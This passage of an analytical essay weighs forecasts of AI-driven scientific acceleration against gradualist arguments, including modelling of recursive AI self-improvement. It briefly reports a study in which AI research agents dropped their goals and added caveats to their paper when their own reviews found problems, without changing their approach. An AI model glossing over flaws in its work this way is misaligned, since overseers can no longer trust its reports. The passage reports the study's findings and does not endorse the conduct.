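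Better research methods may be the most promising route, because a good method can replace a slow experiment. The clearest example so far is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a task biologists cared about. It has now predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year.

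But medicine did not advance 80 years when AlphaFold's protein structures arrived. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, AlphaFold mostly gives a protein's final shape, while experiments also reveal details that matter for how drugs work. When one task becomes 80 times faster, the next slow task limits progress. For all of science to move at that pace, AI would have to produce something like AlphaFold for most of the slow steps in most fields, including steps for which nobody has collected training data.

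### The research effort a millennium requires

None of these writers calculates how much research effort would be needed for a millennium of progress in a decade. The calculation that follows is new, not theirs, but it uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula and their values for its parameters. To speed progress up k-fold and keep it there for T years, research effort has to rise by this factor:

k^(1/λ) × 1.04^(kT)

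Fitting 1,000 years of progress into 10 requires a hundredfold speed-up, and the initial jump to that speed takes 464 times the effort. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must also grow by 4% for each year's worth of progress, which over 1,000 years' worth multiplies it by about 10^17. Multiplying the two factors gives a required increase in effort of about 5 × 10^19, or fifty billion billion, times.

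MacAskill and Moorhouse use a yearly shortcut for a century of progress, compounding 40% growth a year, which is close enough at a speedup factor of 10. At a factor of 100, the same method gives 400% growth a year and a total of only about 4.5 billion, which is too low. A calendar year that contains a hundred ordinary years needs a hundred years' worth of growth in effort. At 4% a year, that is about 50-fold growth (1.04^100), whereas the shortcut gives fivefold. Over a decade, the shortcut underestimates growth by a factor of ten billion.

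If research effort grows at a constant rate instead of jumping at the start, it has to rise about 100-fold every year, or 10^20-fold in total. The table gives the results for slower growth, under the assumptions that thinking is the only input and that research effort rises in step with the computing trend in Genewein and colleagues' report.

| Growth in research effort over ten years | Basis | Years of progress in the decade |
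| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^7 | Conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse | 280 |
| 10^10 | Trend in effective computing power, Genewein and colleagues | 440 |
| 10^14 | Aggressive scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse | 660 |
| 10^17 | Their rapid scenario for the decade from 2025 | 830 |
| 10^20 | What a millennium requires | 1,000 |

Each additional tenfold increase in effort adds fewer than 60 years. The aggressive scenario falls about a third short of a millennium, even before accounting for laboratories. Less duplication among AI researchers would hardly help. Setting λ to 1 lowers the required effort only from 5 × 10^19 to about 10^19, because most of it is due to ideas getting harder to find.

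For effort to grow by a factor of 10^20 in a decade, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 10^13, since hardware supplies 10^7 in the aggressive scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that AI systems learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, and they think the upper limit lies far beyond the human brain. On their estimate, an improvement of 10^13 would require algorithms about 100 million times as efficient as the brain. Aschenbrenner argues that an improvement of 10^5 is plausible but rules out 10^25, which would let anyone train GPT-4 with about ten arithmetical operations. Nobody has made a detailed case for 10^13, which lies between the two.

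### A hundred years in one, or a thousand in ten?

By the same formula, making 100 years of progress in one year takes about 23,000 times the research effort. That makes it much easier than making 1,000 years of progress in 10, although both speed up progress by a factor of 100. Amodei, who is "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, considers it the harder of the two.

The two rankings differ because the formula covers the supply of ideas, while Amodei is considering experiments. He expects an "unavoidable constant delay" that running experiments in parallel can't remove, so a one-year window might end before the first results arrive.

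If every year of the decade brought as much progress as the first, ten years would bring only ten times as much as one, so the two claims would either both be true or both be false. Amodei's view makes sense if progress speeds up over the decade, as he expects once AI finds ways around the early limits, and if most discoveries don't depend on one another.

That second condition is harder to meet over a millennium. Scientists needed X-ray crystallography to find DNA's structure, the structure to learn how to sequence DNA, and sequencing to edit genes with CRISPR. Those four steps took a century, from 1912 to 2012. At that rate, a thousand years would contain a chain of about forty steps, and fitting them into a decade would allow three months for each. Some might need no experiments, and a better scientist might skip others. But anyone who forecasts 1,000 years of progress in 10 has to assume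 that such chains are rare, or that AI can shorten most of their steps to weeks.

### Which thousand years?

The estimates above measure progress against a research workforce that grows 4% a year forever. If the workforce instead stayed at its present size, it would take a thousand years to make the progress that the growing workforce makes in about 115. To make that much progress in a decade, research effort would have to rise about 2,400-fold if the increase came overnight, or 5,600-fold if it grew steadily. The change of baseline alone lowers the requirement by a factor of more than 10^16.

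On this baseline, the conservative scenario supports almost any claim. Today's workforce would need about 145,000 years to produce the scenario's 280 years of steady-pace progress. Even if physical inputs stayed frozen, the decade would contain about 5,500 years of work by today's workforce. Someone who says that AI will do "millennia of research" in a few years may therefore be predicting less technological progress than someone who forecasts three centuries of progress.

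Repeating the economic growth of the last thousand years within a decade would require an acceleration factor of about 18, based on rough figures in *Situational Awareness*. Its table has the world economy doubling every 860 years under farming, every 58 years from 1730, and every 15 years from 1903. At those rates, the economy has doubled about twelve times since 1026, including eight times since 1903. Twelve doublings at the post-1903 pace would take 180 years, or 18 decades. Economic output also grows with population and investment, so this is only a loose guide to technology, but it suggests a factor much closer to the 10 implied by a "century in a decade" than to 100.

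The same table contains some precedent for large jumps. Growth became about 270 times as fast when farming replaced hunting, 15 times as fast with the rise of science and commerce, and 4 times as fast with modern industry. Only the first jump exceeded a hundredfold, and each one was smaller than the last. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson, who expects AI to raise growth gradually rather than in a sudden explosion, has predicted that the economy would double every month to every year. That is 15 to 180 times as fast as doubling every 15 years. So growth could become more than 100 times as fast without one system that rapidly improves itself, if machines did all the work and people could build more of them quickly.

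### Far outside the data

The formula is based on a 23-fold rise in research effort. Applying it to a 10^20-fold rise is an enormous extrapolation, and the result could be too high or too low.

Progress could fall well short of the formula. In the logarithmic version that represents Trammell's objection, a hundredfold speed-up takes about 10^57 times the effort, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. No computer industry could supply that much effort. Aschenbrenner's guess about AI research also implies steeply diminishing returns: a million times more effort would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, an estimate he calls conservative. With λ at 0.75, the same effort would speed it up more than 30,000-fold. He chose the lower figure because researchers would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. Laboratories would impose a similar limit on other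 sciences.

The formula could also overestimate the effort needed. Its parameter β, which measures how fast ideas become harder to find, comes from a century of research by people whose brains did not improve. An idea that takes a large team of people decades might be easy for a much better mind, just as a mathematician can solve in a minute a problem that a roomful of schoolchildren cannot. If ideas became harder to find half as fast for AI as they have for people, the effort needed for a millennium of progress in a decade would fall to a few hundred billion-fold, well within the aggressive scenario.

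Changing one uncertain exponent can therefore make 1,000 years of progress in 10 likely instead of out of reach, and changing the form of the equation can make it impossible. The evidence doesn't settle which version of the model is right. The model still predicts a century of progress in a decade after several unfavourable changes, but it predicts a millennium only with at least one favourable change that nobody has measured.

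### Technological maturity

There may also be less than a millennium of progress left to make. Bostrom defines technological maturity as the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that physics permits. Past that point, more research would produce almost no new technology.

Eric Drexler, an engineer, did much to persuade people that this ceiling is very high. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he argued that machines able to place individual molecules could build almost anything that natural law allows. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes his description of the method, "exploratory engineering", which works out what known physics would let people build, but not when they will build it. Drexler's model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed that rockets could reach space. The method is good evidence that there is room for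 progress, but it doesn't show how fast progress will come. Tsiolkovsky published his main result in 1903, and people landed on the Moon 66 years later.

A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee room for a thousand years of progress. At the steady pace, a millennium multiplies productivity about 250,000-fold. In the United States, that would raise annual output per person from around $75,000 to roughly $19 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that humanity now produces energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use grew in line with output, the economy would need 25 times all of that sunlight, so it would have to use energy far more efficiently or expand into space.

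The limit on progress can be much closer in individual fields. Transistor counts grew 35% a year for four decades. A thousand years at that rate would multiply them by about 10^130, but the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Even with AI, the chip industry cannot achieve a millennium's worth of progress at that rate.

Nobody knows how far technology could raise productivity across the whole economy. If it could still rise 1,000-fold, about 550 years of progress would remain at the steady pace. If it could rise 100-fold, about 370 years would remain. Measured by the output of today's workforce, that 100-fold increase would represent two million years of work. Progress would also probably slow before it reached the limit. Genewein and colleagues note that runaway growth in natural systems usually meets resistance early and flattens into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody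 knows where this would happen for AI that automates AI research.

A ceiling on progress might not matter much to someone waiting for a treatment. If only 400 years of progress remain and AI completes them in a decade, the forecast of a millennium of progress would be wrong, but people would still have nearly every cure that physics allows. Genewein and colleagues warn that even an AI far more capable than any human organisation may not be able to cure ageing.

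## The case that progress will stay gradual

People who expect gradual change think models like MacAskill and Moorhouse's leave out most of what happens between a discovery and its effect on ordinary life. The best-known version of their view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI will transform the economy, but over decades.

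"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species whose own abilities determine what happens next. It presents its forecast as a median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it.

### Four stages, each with its own pace

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan illustrates the argument with software. Invention produces new methods, such as language models that can write code. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as coding agents. In early adoption, people learn what the products are good for, often by using them badly. Adaptation comes last, when companies, training and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even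 in software.

Each stage has its own obstacles, and a major one for products at present is reliability. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, so a company can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Both agents would get the same score on ordinary benchmarks. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose steeply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

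Habit slows early adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. They argue that a company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many people use it, for how long and for what. Some barriers can fall quickly, though. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right model automatically.

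Adaptation is slowest because many people have to change how they work together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, and a more capable AI model wouldn't change that by itself.

Software development also has slow steps like those that limited AlphaFold's effect on medicine. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. By that estimate, a project would finish only one and a half times as fast if coding and debugging took no time.

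### Steam, electricity and computing

The estimate of decades is based on earlier technologies. Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and kept everything else, which didn't work well. The large gains came once they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan says this took 40 years and also required new ways to train and hire workers.

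The dates fit that account. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David. Manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly in the 1920s.

*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, because until then the industries that used it were a small part of the economy. Computing was quicker, though in 1987 the economist Robert Solow could still remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up about eight years later.

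| Technology | Practical starting point | Productivity gains appear | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam | 1769, James Watt's patent | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity | 1882, Edison's New York station | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computing | 1971, first commercial microprocessor | Mid-1990s | About 25 years |

The starting points are debatable. The gaps become roughly 120, 90 and 50 years if they are counted from the first working steam engine in 1712, Michael Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction in 1831 and the first electronic computers of the mid-1940s. On either count, the gap for computing is less than half the gap for steam. Kishtainy concludes that society has become better at putting new technologies to use. He thinks AI will probably raise productivity faster than earlier technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts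 expect.

If the gap shrank again by the same proportion, it would be about 15 years for AI. The gains would then arrive in the late 2030s, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Three cases are far too few to rely on, but they suggest that the low end of "decades" is a more reasonable guess than the high end.

### How far adoption has got

AI adoption appears to be at an early point on the same path. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had at least some effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

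The number of users also overstates how much people use generative AI. In 2025 slides for a World Bank conference, again titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the whole pattern so ordinary that it is boring.

Gradualists predict flat profits, but so would someone who thinks AI is useless. A factory owner who had just bought electric motors that would earn a great deal in twenty years had the same flat profits as one whose motors would never pay off. A survey of businesses also doesn't measure research, and a few hundred laboratories could change the rate of discovery without moving the survey's average.

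### What the modest growth forecasts assume

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest prominent forecasts of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of these, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

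At an ordinary growth rate of 1.25% a year, that is about six months of extra progress, or an acceleration factor of 1.05. Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because early studies of AI looked at tasks that are easy to learn.

People most readily attack the assumption about the share of tasks, since AI can do far more in 2026 than it could in 2024. But even if firms made the same 14% saving on every task in the economy, productivity would rise 14%, or about 11 years' worth, and the decade would contain 21 years of progress. To get near a century, AI would have to cut costs far more deeply or invent new technology. Acemoglu leaves out new technology because large advances from AI changing how science works seem unlikely within ten years. His result is therefore a forecast of what AI does as a tool for existing work. It isn't independent evidence against a technology explosion,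 because he assumed there wouldn't be one.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different estimates of exposure, adoption and savings into Acemoglu's formula. Their median is an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth a year, ten times his figure. That implies about 15 years of progress in a decade, which would be a historic boom but far less than a century's worth.

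William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like if it were heading towards unlimited growth. Kishtainy recounts that Nordhaus devised several tests and found the economy far from passing most of them, because so much of it is physical, including work such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers. Robots might eventually do both, so this argument is more about timing than about a permanent limit.

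### Could AI slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much for discovery itself. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they respond to the forecast of a century of progress in a decade with what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially for more than a century, yet progress has stayed level or slowed. Universities and funders reward publishing a lot, so researchers publish whether or not they have discovered much. AI makes papers easier to produce, and could widen the gap between publication and progress.

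AI could also add errors to research. Researchers who don't understand machine learning well can now use it anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor's review identified more than 600 papers affected by mistakes in its use. AI may also draw scientists towards the same few topics, the ones with plenty of data. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites the main study of this, by Hao and colleagues in *Nature* (2026), which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that science covers shrinks by about 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to take up AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates its effect on output.

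The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different concern in September 2026, in a post that *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* reproduces. He wrote that a company could use enormous computing power to have AI solve a famous problem in private, yet add almost nothing to mathematics, because much of a hard problem's value lies in the methods people develop while working on it. A few days later, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to finish it first with AI. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would end centuries of openness.

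When people do the research, results that nobody understands are hard to build on. If AI systems build directly on each other's results, human understanding becomes less of a limit on speed. Narayanan replies that understanding is central to why people do science, and that treating it as friction misses the point. This is a good reply for mathematics, but it is less persuasive for medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

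Another explanation for the paradox is that ideas are getting harder to find. The decline that Bloom and colleagues measured extends to chip-making, where companies have strong reason to care more about results than publications. If so, science would have slowed even with perfect incentives, and it needs a large supply of additional thinking. The evidence that AI degrades the scientific literature is fairly good, but the evidence that this harm outweighs AI's help with discovery is much weaker.

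### Too little ability, or too slow a world?

Gradualists often argue both that AI will not become capable enough to do the work of discovery and that real-world constraints would slow progress even with very capable AI. Someone can accept either claim without the other, and the events of 2026 affect the two very differently.

In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), a response to Leopold Aschenbrenner in the magazine *Nautilus*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder agrees that AI will soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms. She disagrees that an intelligence explosion would follow, because of limits on energy and data. Aschenbrenner expects the most advanced AI to need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, while a typical power plant supplies about one. AI has also already learned from most of the data easily available online, and much of what it still lacks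 is in people's heads or in the behaviour of physical objects.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots will gather the data and build factories that make more robots. Hossenfelder asks who will mine and transport the materials for those factories. If more robots do that too, the plan requires the whole economy to change at once, because nobody can scale up one advanced product without scaling up every component in it. She thinks this will take decades at best.

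This objection is strong against an industrial explosion within a few years, but weaker against the idea that AI could improve quickly through better software on its existing computers. Hossenfelder does expect AI to find treatments and solutions without new experiments, because they are already scattered across a published literature too large for any person to read.

The claim about ability looks much weaker than it did in mid-2026. In July, Narayanan told his audience that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the Eureka moments in which a scientist connects two unrelated fields. In September, OpenAI's system found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that nobody had believed in one ten years earlier. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis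 in November. Narayanan had acknowledged that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and mathematics is the clearest case. But a checker can only confirm a proof after someone has found it, and the best mathematicians had failed to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

The claim about ability in research that is harder to check has better support. Narayanan and Kapoor were part of a team that tested it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the work and rejected both attempts.

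In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after trying them on poor data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with over half of the budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to their paper instead of changing their approach.

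The study's sample was very small, at two papers, and the judges knew they were reading AI-written work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their known position in this debate could have influenced the study. The agents failed mostly through poor judgement and a lack of persistence, which better training might fix, so the study is weak evidence about the agents of 2028, though reasonable evidence about those of mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the test on newer models.

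None of this affects the second claim much. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they expect slow effects even if abilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. Narayanan was still defending it in October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes result, on the podcast episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The position is consistent, but hardly anything that happens inside a laboratory could count against it. The exception is AI learning to improve itself, which they admit in a footnote would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

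Some people who expect slower change now put a sizeable probability on an intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, once expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. In a November 2026 debate that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. A 20% chance within about two years is too high to reflect confidence in gradual change. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but his earlier forecast was about economic growth, so the two dates don't show how far his view has moved.

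### A fast frontier in a slow economy

Progress can be very fast in a few places even when average adoption is slow. If a tenth of the economy advanced at ten times its usual pace and the rest didn't speed up, the average would be only 1.9 times normal. This is how steam could transform cotton mills for decades while barely affecting Britain's overall productivity. Likewise, a new vaccine needs one successful research group and a manufacturer, whether or not accountants have started using AI.

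The gradualists reply that developers can't advance the frontier itself until they have seen how existing systems fail in ordinary use. Prospect gives their example of self-driving cars, which took far longer than people expected because so many different rare events happen on the roads, such as a box falling off a lorry. A car can learn about these only by driving, but people won't let it drive much until it is safe. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, identifies a central step in the argument as the claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous round is in wide use.

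If that were true of everything, progress at the frontier could never get far ahead of adoption. But in mathematics, AI systems went from competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis without waiting for businesses to reorganise, because they could try a proof, have a computer check it and try again. The claim is clearly true of medicine to some degree, since a drug's effects show up only in patients, and drug executives raise much the same objection. Most of science lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine.

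The other answer is that a laboratory discovery helps nobody until people use it. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* applies this to AI itself, arguing that the best model in the world achieves little while it sits on its developer's servers, and that armies, governments and companies will all find it hard to use. Slow adoption would hold back productivity and years of life gained, but not technical knowledge, so whether it counts against a "century of progress in a decade" depends on how progress is measured.

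Critics reply that the barriers to adoption are largely things people do, and that AI might learn to do those as well. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, claims that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can match every human ability. That is too simple, because an AI regulator would still have to wait five years for the results of a five-year trial, but it is right about many of the delays in the adoption of electricity. Factories adapted slowly partly because they already had buildings, managers and workers who knew the old way, whereas a company run by AI systems from the start would have nobody to retrain.

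Narayanan doesn't claim that such companies are impossible. He thinks governments should prevent a world where AI owns firms and hires and fires people, because it would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI behaved well. He and Kapoor say their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction. To that extent, they are recommending gradual progress, and a country or company that wanted to move faster could choose differently.

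## Whether automated AI research would keep speeding itself up

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their forecast of gradual change is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario depends on AI doing so. AI already helps with AI research, but it is unclear whether that help will make progress faster and faster or give it one boost that fades.

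### How the loop works

AI systems first take over research on AI software, which includes training methods, data and the code that runs the models. Their work produces a model that is more capable or that does the same job with less computing power. The company puts the new model to work on research almost immediately. The same chips now run more automated researchers, or better ones, to work on the next improvement.

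*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, focuses on software because software improvements can feed back into AI research quickly. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction before it speeds up research.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers, but the initial automated workforce could be far larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's work for a day. That would be enough for 20 million automated researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that none of the capacity goes to customers.

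### Why r decides the outcome

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each doubling of efficiency tends to take more work than the last. The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between the larger workforce and this rising difficulty as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and researchers never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much work, they finish it in the same time as before, and r is 1. If it takes only 1.5 times as much work, they finish in three quarters of the time, and r is about 1.7. If it takes 2.7 times as much, they need a third longer, and r is about 0.7.

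| | r about 1.7 | r = 1 | r about 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third doubling | 6.8 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Fourth doubling | 5.1 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 45 months | 10 years | 50 years |

If r is 1.7, the successive doubling times of 12, 9, 6.75, … months add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 48 months, so unlimited doublings would fit into four years. If r is 0.7, progress slows without stopping, and a thousandfold gain takes half a century.

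The formula must stop applying before the 48 months are up. The twentieth doubling would take a day and a half and the thirtieth about two hours, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that unlimited growth in a finite time requires infinitely many cycles of self-improvement. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can fit, and growth stays finite however much each cycle achieves.

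Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around it, take seconds, but they soon run out of improvements if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the loop, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling.

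Some parts of AI software have little room left to improve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can only improve twofold. Other parts have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Even if self-improvement eventually reaches a limit, it could go through ten doublings first.

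### What the estimates of r show

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. They usually measure efficiency by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an older result. Effort is harder to measure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose 2025 estimates Chan and colleagues rely on, measured it by counting the distinct authors publishing in each field.

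Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, and 0.4 to 2.7 for the remaining field. The last two extend below 1, so the loop could fade in those fields. Tadepalli (2026) compares other published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The lowest central value is 0.83, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found for computer chess. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give only a range, from 1 to 4.

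Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's figures, an r of about 1.4, to calculate how quickly AI software would improve after full automation. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, the time in which better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a given model. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. AI software would then be improving more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Medicine and the economy would not necessarily speed up by the same factor.

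The result is very sensitive to r. The table below repeats the calculation for other values of r, with the same first doubling time of 4.5 months and the same β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) of 1.01.

| r | Time from full automation to a tenfold speed-up | Gain in software efficiency by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 1.4 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.2 | 31 months | 90,000-fold |
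| 1.07 | 7 years | 10^14-fold |
| Below 1 | Never | – |

An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but may not be enough. Aschenbrenner considers a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency plausible. If that is roughly the limit, progress could barely speed up tenfold before reaching it with an r of 1.2, and with an r of 1.07 AI would reach the limit long before progress sped up much.

The 17-month figure also depends on an unusually high value of λ, the parameter for duplicated work. Chan and colleagues use an average in which λ is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6. The usual maximum is 1. With λ at 0.75, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, and r still at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months and require a 60,000-fold gain in efficiency. That would still be very fast, but efficiency would need much more room to improve.

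Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates are based on training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a finished model runs, and nobody knows whether research has similar returns for both. The data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, help much more at large scale, so part of the apparent return to research may be a return to bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

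The true value of r could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after main training. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to more ordinary researchers, which may undervalue it. Nobody yet knows which errors are larger, so the published range is weak evidence that r is above 1 and even weaker evidence of how far above 1 it is.

### What could hold the loop back

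Even millions of automated researchers would have to share a company's computers to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Better software might not relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments. Suppose a company's largest training run uses all its chips, and an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power. The company can then run at most a hundred informative experiments at a time. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the largest training run achieves twice as much, but an informative experiment still needs 1% of the chips. The limit therefore remains a hundred experiments at a time, however many researchers the company adds.

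Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how easily research labour can replace computing power. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as suggesting that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and automated researchers might do this better. But small experiments may miss what matters in the largest models. An inexpensive way to learn more would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

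Data is probably a smaller obstacle for AI research than for other fields. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, but models increasingly learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. AI research suits this method because an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. In biology the feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. Automated AI research could therefore produce AIs that are superb at AI research but less good at predicting what a drug does in a patient.

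Tasks that AI can't do are a more general limit on acceleration. If a tenth of the work on a project stays at human speed, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, so continued acceleration requires the human part to keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this limit, but they acknowledge having no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

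The time needed to train models conflicts most directly with the forecast. In the 17-month series, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, but only five three-month training runs would fit back to back in the whole period. Developers can keep improving an existing model between runs, and more efficient methods could reach the same ability with less training. If neither works well enough, progress would have to come in a few very large jumps or take longer than 17 months.

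### Efficiency against capability

Tadepalli objects to counting research effort as a single total, which would imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

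An explosion requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1, and the lower of the two determines its pace. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so the automated workforce does more kinds of work without growing.

Tadepalli combines four estimates and estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

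To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the threshold.

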